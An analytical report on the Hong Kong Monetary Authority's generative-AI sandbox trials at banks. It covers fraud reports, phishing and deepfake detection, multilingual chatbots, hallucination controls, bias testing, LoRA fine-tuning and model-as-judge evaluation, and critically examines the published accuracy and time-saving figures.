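Hang Seng's first-cohort trial tested the automation of fraud investigation on synthetic data. In the result the bank published, the extracted data matched the reference data by over 90%, 信報財經新聞 reports. The HKMA has not linked this result to the unnamed bank's trial, and HSBC (2024) had also listed fraud investigation among its planned sandbox projects.

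A 90% match could still leave errors in most fraud reports, because each report contains many facts. If a report has 20 fields, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, all 20 will be right in about 12% of reports. The real share would probably be higher, since errors tend to cluster in difficult cases, but an investigator would still have to check every report against the source. Hang Seng did not give the number of test cases or explain how it calculated the match, and real fraud files are likely to be messier than synthetic ones.

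### Phishing emails and deepfakes

One bank in the cohort used a model to classify emails as "legitimate" or "phishing", meaning emails that trick people into giving away passwords or money. The bank's prompt listed the features to look for: suspicious or mismatched links, requests for personal or financial information, urgent language, poor grammar and inconsistencies in the sender's address. The HKMA reported that this detailed prompt helped the model classify emails more accurately, but did not give a figure.

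Poor grammar is becoming a weaker clue because criminals can use language models to write fluent emails. The prompt the HKMA published also offered only two labels, so an ambiguous email had to go under one of them, whereas the bank with the customer-matching model could send ambiguous cases to a person.

The cohort's anti-fraud projects included identifying deepfakes in video, but the HKMA published no results for this work. Deepfakes are a pressing problem for Hong Kong banks because a bank that never meets a customer depends heavily on a selfie or a video. Customers opened 74% of new accounts remotely in the last quarter of 2025, according to the HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026).

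The first published figure comes from the second cohort. Ping An Digital Bank (2026) reported over 96% accuracy for a system that checks customers' selfies for forged or manipulated faces. It did not report separately how many deepfakes the system missed and how many genuine customers it wrongly flagged. A bank needs both numbers because almost everyone who opens an account is genuine, so even a small rate of false alarms would flag far more genuine customers than there are fraudsters.

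### The headline results

The HKMA summarized the first cohort's business results in six numbers. It gave no sample size or error rate for any of them, and only one has a baseline in units of time.

| Published result | Published baseline |
|---|---|
| 30–80% less time to prepare suspicious transaction reports and case narratives | None in hours or minutes |
| About five minutes to process a memo document | One day |
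| 60% less time to produce "high-quality outputs" | Manual methods, with no time given |
| A fine-tuned model analysed 100% of case narratives | Samples covering "only a fraction" of cases |
| Users rated 86% of outputs favourably | None |
| Users rated over 70% of credit assessments as valuable references | None |

With time savings of 30% to 80%, a report that used to take two hours would take between 24 and 84 minutes. The HKMA did not explain whether the difference came from the banks, the types of case or the methods of measurement. It also did not say whether the time includes checking the draft. An investigator who has to verify every amount may lose much of the time the model saved.

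The same question applies even more to the memo figure. The five minutes could be the software's processing time, while the original day could include hours when the document sat in a queue. The saving is probably real, but a bank cannot use the ratio as it stands to plan staffing.

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported two of the figures differently from the HKMA. It applied the 60% to risk assessment reports, while the HKMA referred only to high-quality outputs. It also reported that 86% of users rated the system favourably, but the HKMA counted outputs. The difference matters because a few enthusiastic testers could have rated hundreds of outputs.

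Users found at least 70% of the credit assessments valuable as references, but an officer can find an assessment valuable even if it contains an error. Without ratings for assessments written by people, there is also no way to tell whether 70% is good.

Analysing every case narrative may be the most important result of the six, even if the model makes mistakes. Suppose a bank has 10,000 narratives, of which 100 contain a risk that staff overlooked. Reviewers who read a random sample of 500 would find about five of those risks. If a model analysed all 10,000, caught 80% of the risks and wrongly flagged 5% of the other narratives, staff would have 575 flagged narratives to read and would find 80 of the risks. With a false alarm rate of 20%, however, they would have to read over 2,000. The value of full coverage therefore depends on error rates that the HKMA did not publish.

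Raymond Chan, the HKMA's executive director for enforcement and anti-money laundering, wrote in the foreword to its June 2026 paper on financial crime that AI "should not be confined to accelerating documentation". In the same paper, the HKMA told bank boards to expect clear evidence that AI was improving detection while reducing unnecessary alerts. Most of the first cohort's figures measure how quickly paperwork was done or how satisfied users were. Only the full coverage of case narratives relates directly to detection, and the HKMA did not publish how many risks the model found that sampling had missed.

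## Trials in customer service and market information

The HKMA explained how the first-cohort banks built and tested their customer chatbots, but it published no accuracy figures for them. The figures it did publish for customer service and market information are about choosing and training models, and most come from one bank that used a small model to analyse financial news.

### A chatbot in three languages

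One bank built a chatbot to answer questions in English, Traditional Chinese (used in Hong Kong) and Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China). According to the HKMA, the bank extracted English questions and answers from its public website by hand. This was slower than using a crawler, but the bank wanted to be sure that the material was accurate and relevant.

The bank then fine-tuned a small, 3-billion-parameter model as a trial. The model performed better in some languages than in others. The HKMA did not name the weaker ones, but the source material was in English, so the Chinese answers were probably worse. To even out the model's performance, the bank used the English set to generate matching versions in Traditional and Simplified Chinese.

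Keeping English as the "single source of truth" makes the data easier to maintain. When a card's annual fee changes, staff can correct the English answer and produce the other two versions from it. But a mistake in the English then reaches customers in all three languages. Translation can also add mistakes, and the HKMA warned that automatic translation needs specific instructions and checking because banking terms differ between Traditional and Simplified Chinese. For example, a Hong Kong bank usually calls a cash machine 櫃員機, while a mainland customer is more likely to say 取款机, which converting 櫃員機 character by character would not produce.

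Next, the bank tested the model on questions that were not in the training data, found the subjects it handled badly and added questions and answers on them. It split complicated questions so that each covered only one point. For example, "What does the card cost, and can my husband have one too?" would become two questions. The bank used other language models to generate alternative wordings of each question, and its own experts reviewed these before using them.

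The small trial run was a sensible precaution because it exposed the language problem early and with few resources. The later testing is harder to judge because the bank had added material on the subjects where its test had exposed weaknesses. If it then repeated the same test, the score would have risen partly for that reason. The bank needed a fresh set of questions, and the HKMA did not say whether it used one. The HKMA also did not mention any test using the mix of colloquial Cantonese and English that many Hong Kong customers type, which differs considerably from the formal Chinese that a translation of a bank's website would produce.

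China Construction Bank (Asia) tested Smart Engage, a tool that gives personalised answers to questions about the bank's products. In its announcement, CCB (Asia) (2025) reported that the models "accurately interpreted" what customers wanted, and credited better data, fine-tuning and improved prompts. The announcement did not include an accuracy figure.

### Controlling hallucination

The banks combined several methods to stop their models from inventing answers. In the HKMA's example of one method, a customer asks about the penalty for withdrawing a 12-month fixed deposit early. The chatbot answers that the customer loses 60 days of interest, and cites section 4.2 and paragraph 12 of the deposit's terms and conditions.

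RAG supplies the model with the relevant text, and the prompt specifies how to use it. One bank's prompt for its website chatbot listed the bank's products, defined which questions were out of scope and required the chatbot to consult the bank's data before answering any query. The HKMA also published a sample prompt that restricts the model to the product information supplied. If the answer is not there, the model must apologise and give the customer a telephone number.

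Banks generally found that prompts alone could not produce consistently good answers. A small change in wording could alter the output significantly, and it was hard to tell why a prompt worked one time and failed another. A prompt is only more text for the model to process, so an instruction not to speculate makes speculation less likely, but the software does not enforce it.

Fine-tuning can also introduce errors. One bank found that product and service names in its training data made the model less accurate, possibly because the names were not natural language. The bank trained the model to write placeholders instead. The model might produce "The annual fee for [CARD] is [FEE]", and ordinary software would fill in the card name and fee from a live database. This is probably the most reliable of the methods for names and prices because the model does not generate them.

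The remaining control is over how the model picks each word. One bank used these settings for answering customers' product questions:

- **Temperature of 0.1 to 0.3.** A temperature below 1 makes likely words likelier and unlikely words rarer.
- **Top-p of 0.4 to 0.6.** The software keeps only the most likely words, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches this level.
- **Top-k of 10 to 30.** The software keeps at most this many words.

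If a word's original probability is p and the temperature is T, the word's new probability is p^(1/T) divided by the sum of p^(1/T) over all the words. The table shows an invented example in which the model is about to state how many days of interest the customer loses.

| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 98.7% |
| 30 | 25% | 1.2% |
| 90 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 7 | 5% | under 0.001% |

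At a temperature of 1, with no other limits, the chatbot would give the wrong number 40% of the time. At 0.2, it would do so about once in 80 answers. A top-p of 0.5 removes that risk, because the probability of "60" alone exceeds 50% and the software discards the other options, leaving nothing for top-k to remove.

These settings make the answer consistent, but not necessarily true. If the model had given "90" the 60% probability, it would tell every customer that the penalty was 90 days. Accuracy therefore depends on retrieval. When retrieval supplies the right paragraph, the model is much more likely to rank "60" first, and the low temperature then keeps it from choosing another number.

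The citation lets customers and staff check the answer, and software could also confirm that the cited paragraph contains the number 60. Neither check would catch an outdated document. If the bank has changed the penalty but left the old terms in its database, the chatbot may cite the old paragraph accurately and still give the wrong penalty.

The HKMA listed three useful measures for chatbots: the share of answers that agree with the bank's documents, the share containing invented or unverifiable information, and the response time. It did not publish results for any of them, so outsiders cannot tell how well the combination worked or which part contributed most. A bank could find out by putting the same 1,000 questions to the full system and then to versions that each have one control switched off.

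### Testing a chatbot for bias

One bank tested whether its chatbot answered differently depending on a customer's gender, race, age, nationality or income. For each attribute, it defined a "privileged" group, which had historically received better treatment, and a "non-privileged" group. It then wrote some neutral questions and some pairs that were identical except for one attribute. A pair might look like this:

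- "I am a 35-year-old man with HK$500,000 to save. What do you suggest?"
- "I am a 35-year-old woman with HK$500,000 to save. What do you suggest?"

Before comparing the answers, the bank replaced demographic details in them with placeholders. "As a man of 35" and "As a woman of 35" would both become "As a [GENDER] of 35". Without this masking, the software would count the repeated detail as a difference in treatment.

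The bank assessed more than 500 results. It used BLEU and ROUGE-L to measure overlap in wording. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. The bank also converted the answers into numbers representing their meaning and calculated how close these were. It used language models to assess whether each answer was clear and concise, and to classify its tone.

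In its account of the test, the HKMA gave the 0-to-5 scale for the wording scores but gave no bias scores and did not say whether the bank had found any bias.

The paired design is sound, but similar wording does not guarantee equal treatment. If the chatbot told one customer "You are eligible for this loan" and the other "You are not eligible for this loan", the replies would have a ROUGE-L score of 0.92 out of 1, or 4.6 on a five-point scale, despite being opposite answers. Fair answers can also differ, since a customer with a higher income may qualify for a different card. Someone has to read at least the pairs with different advice and decide whether the difference is justified.

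The sample was also fairly small for five attributes. If all 500 results came from paired questions and the bank divided them equally among the attributes, each attribute had 50 pairs. A bias that affected one pair in 100 would have about a 60% chance of not appearing in any of them.

The bank planned to reduce bias by instructing the model to act as an objective adviser and by filtering certain words out of customers' questions. In the HKMA's example of filtering, software changes "Is this product suitable for an elderly retiree?" into a question about "an individual with a low-risk tolerance and fixed income". This is meant to prevent assumptions based on age, but the new wording still relies on one, because a wealthy retiree may be willing to take risks. The chatbot could avoid the problem by asking the customer about risk tolerance and income.

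### Training a small model on financial news

Another bank trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find investment opportunities in financial news. The model had to link each article to the industries it affected, including suppliers and buyers, and explain the connection.

The bank collected articles from public websites and had a much larger language model write step-by-step analyses of them. It then trained the small model on these analyses, which is a form of knowledge distillation. The small model is cheaper to run, but it may also learn the large one's mistakes.

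For the first version, the bank used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper alternative to full fine-tuning. A language model keeps most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA leaves each original table, W, as it is and trains two thin tables, B and A, which multiply together to give a correction:

W′ = W + B × A

A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and eight columns, and A has eight rows and 4,096 columns, the bank trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many, which saves memory and computing time. But such a small correction can make only fairly simple changes to the table, which may not be enough for an unfamiliar task.

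Several first-cohort banks used LoRA. One found that its model lost less than 3% in accuracy compared with full fine-tuning and needed much less hardware. Chu said that another team had used it to train a model in days instead of months to recommend banking products. Some banks used QLoRA, which also stores the original parameters less precisely. At 16 bits each, 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes, but at four bits they take up 3.5. The HKMA warned that QLoRA can make the model slightly less accurate and the training slower.

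The financial news bank developed three versions of its model and compared successive versions on 500 test articles. It used a language model to assess how logically each version justified its conclusions and how well it covered the affected industries.

| Version | Training | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | LoRA | Covered 50% more industries than the original model; longer, more detailed output |
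| 2.0 | Half the training data replaced with augmented data | Preferred to version 1.0 in 60% of analyses |
| 3.0 | Full fine-tuning with augmented data | Preferred in over 70% of cases for logic and 69% for industry coverage |

Augmented data here means artificial variations on the original examples. The HKMA attributed most of version 2.0's improvement to better coverage of industries and only a little to better logic.

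Chance is unlikely to explain these preferences. If two versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 300 to 200 in the 500 comparisons would be very rare. But a preference rate doesn't measure how much better the winner is. Version 3.0 could win 70% of the comparisons by being slightly clearer each time. That may be why full fine-tuning looks so much better here, even though another bank lost less than 3% in accuracy by using LoRA.

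### What a model's judgement measures

The HKMA described how to set up a language model as a judge. The bank writes a prompt with clear criteria and a scoring scale, inserts the answer to be judged and asks for a score with a brief reason. It then averages the scores and examines the failures. In the HKMA's sample prompt, the judge rates a chatbot's answer from 1 to 5 for fairness, avoidance of stereotypes and inclusivity.

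This works best when the judge has something to check against. A judge that has the deposit terms can tell whether "60 days" matches them. It is much harder to tell whether a news article points to a good investment, because the outcome is not yet known.

In the financial news trial, the bank also calculated "hit rates" for all three versions, using the analysis of a model called LLM-1 as the reference. The HKMA did not give the exact formula, but if a hit means naming an industry that LLM-1 also named, the rate measures agreement with LLM-1, not accuracy. For example, an article might report new subsidies for electric buses. LLM-1 lists bus makers, batteries and charging equipment, while the small model lists batteries, charging equipment and copper. The small model has matched two of LLM-1's three industries, so its hit rate is 67%, even if copper companies then gain the most and bus makers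 lose money. Listing bus makers instead of copper would have raised its score to 100%.

The hit rate therefore measures agreement with LLM-1. The judge's preferences have a similar weakness, since a large model also wrote the analyses used to train the small one. A judge may favour answers that resemble its own, or longer ones. The HKMA did not say whether the teacher, the judge and LLM-1 were the same model, or whether people had checked any of the judge's decisions.

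The HKMA concluded that each round of training had brought "measurable improvements in accuracy", especially for news about a particular industry, and that this supported using such models in capital markets. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a cheap model can learn to produce analyses much like an expensive one's. To measure investment value, the bank would have to record which industries the model picked and compare their share prices with the wider market over, say, the following three months. The articles would have to be newer than the model's training data, so that the model could not already have learned the outcome.

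The second cohort's tests of AI checking AI raise the same issue, which a bank can address with fairly little work. Two analysts could independently compare 100 pairs of answers without knowing which version produced each answer. If the analysts agree with each other much more often than with the AI judge, the bank should not rely on the judge's preferences.

### Choosing a smaller model

One bank compared two models from the same family and found that the 14-billion-parameter version took about half as long to respond as the 32-billion-parameter version, while achieving around 80% of its performance. The HKMA called the smaller model the more efficient choice for processing large volumes and responding to customers in real time.

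How much the loss matters depends on what "performance" means, which the HKMA did not explain. If it means accuracy, and the larger model answers 95% of questions correctly, a smaller model with 80% of its performance would answer 76% correctly. The share of wrong answers would rise from 5% to 24%, and few banks would accept that to save a second or two. If it means a score for style, the loss may hardly matter.

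The HKMA reported that small models fine-tuned for one task could match or surpass larger ones, and Chu gave the example of a small model for fraud investigation that was about as accurate as a much larger general one. A bank therefore has good reason to try a small model first, but it should compare error rates on its own task before choosing it for its speed.

### Market commentary videos

One bank used generative AI to make videos of investment market commentary. It assessed picture quality, movement accuracy, how well the lips matched the speech, and whether the language in each version was correct. It also surveyed customers from its "insight community", who had volunteered to test the videos before launch. These customers rated the videos on measures such as smoothness, naturalness and overall satisfaction.

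The HKMA did not publish these ratings or the number of customers who took part. It reported elsewhere that users had rated 86% of outputs favourably, but did not link that figure to the videos. Volunteers may also be more enthusiastic about new technology than the bank's other customers.

None of the published criteria covers the accuracy of the market commentary. A presenter that spoke fluent Cantonese with perfect lip movements could score well on all of them while stating the wrong interest rate. Telling viewers that the video is artificial also matters more when the presenter looks natural. The HKMA's August 2024 circular on consumer protection requires such disclosure for generative AI generally, but the HKMA did not say whether the test videos carried a notice.

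### HSBC's trials

When the HKMA selected the first cohort in December 2024, HSBC announced four use cases:

- Market insights tailored for its sales staff
- Chatbots for general customer inquiries
- Better fraud investigation
- Real-time analysis of calls to support transaction monitoring

The first resembles the financial news trial and the second resembles the multilingual chatbot trial, but the HKMA did not name the banks involved in those trials, so HSBC may not have taken part in either.

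On 26 August 2025, HSBC announced that it had finished a series of internal experiments with chatbots, which simulated various customer interactions (HSBC, 2025). Kazimierz Kelles-Krauz, its head of digital channels and AI for wealth and personal banking in Hong Kong, said the tests had "confirmed its feasibility in autonomously handling customer interactions" without passing them to human staff. Kelles-Krauz added that a bank would need a proper risk assessment and appropriate controls.

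HSBC did not state in the announcement how many conversations it had tested, how many the chatbot completed alone or how many of its answers were correct. The claim is believable for simple questions, such as those about branch opening hours, which a chatbot can answer without help. But a low escalation rate does not show that a chatbot works well, because one that confidently answers every question, including those it gets wrong, never escalates any. The bank needs to measure how often the chatbot resolves queries correctly and how often it hands over those it cannot resolve.

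The figures in the announcement come from a survey of over 500 HSBC customers that month, in which 72% said they used generative AI in their daily lives and 80% were willing to use it to manage their money. Half named privacy as their main concern, 49% doubted the accuracy of AI services and 44% were unsure whether such services would meet their needs. The survey shows that many customers are interested, but not how well the chatbot works.
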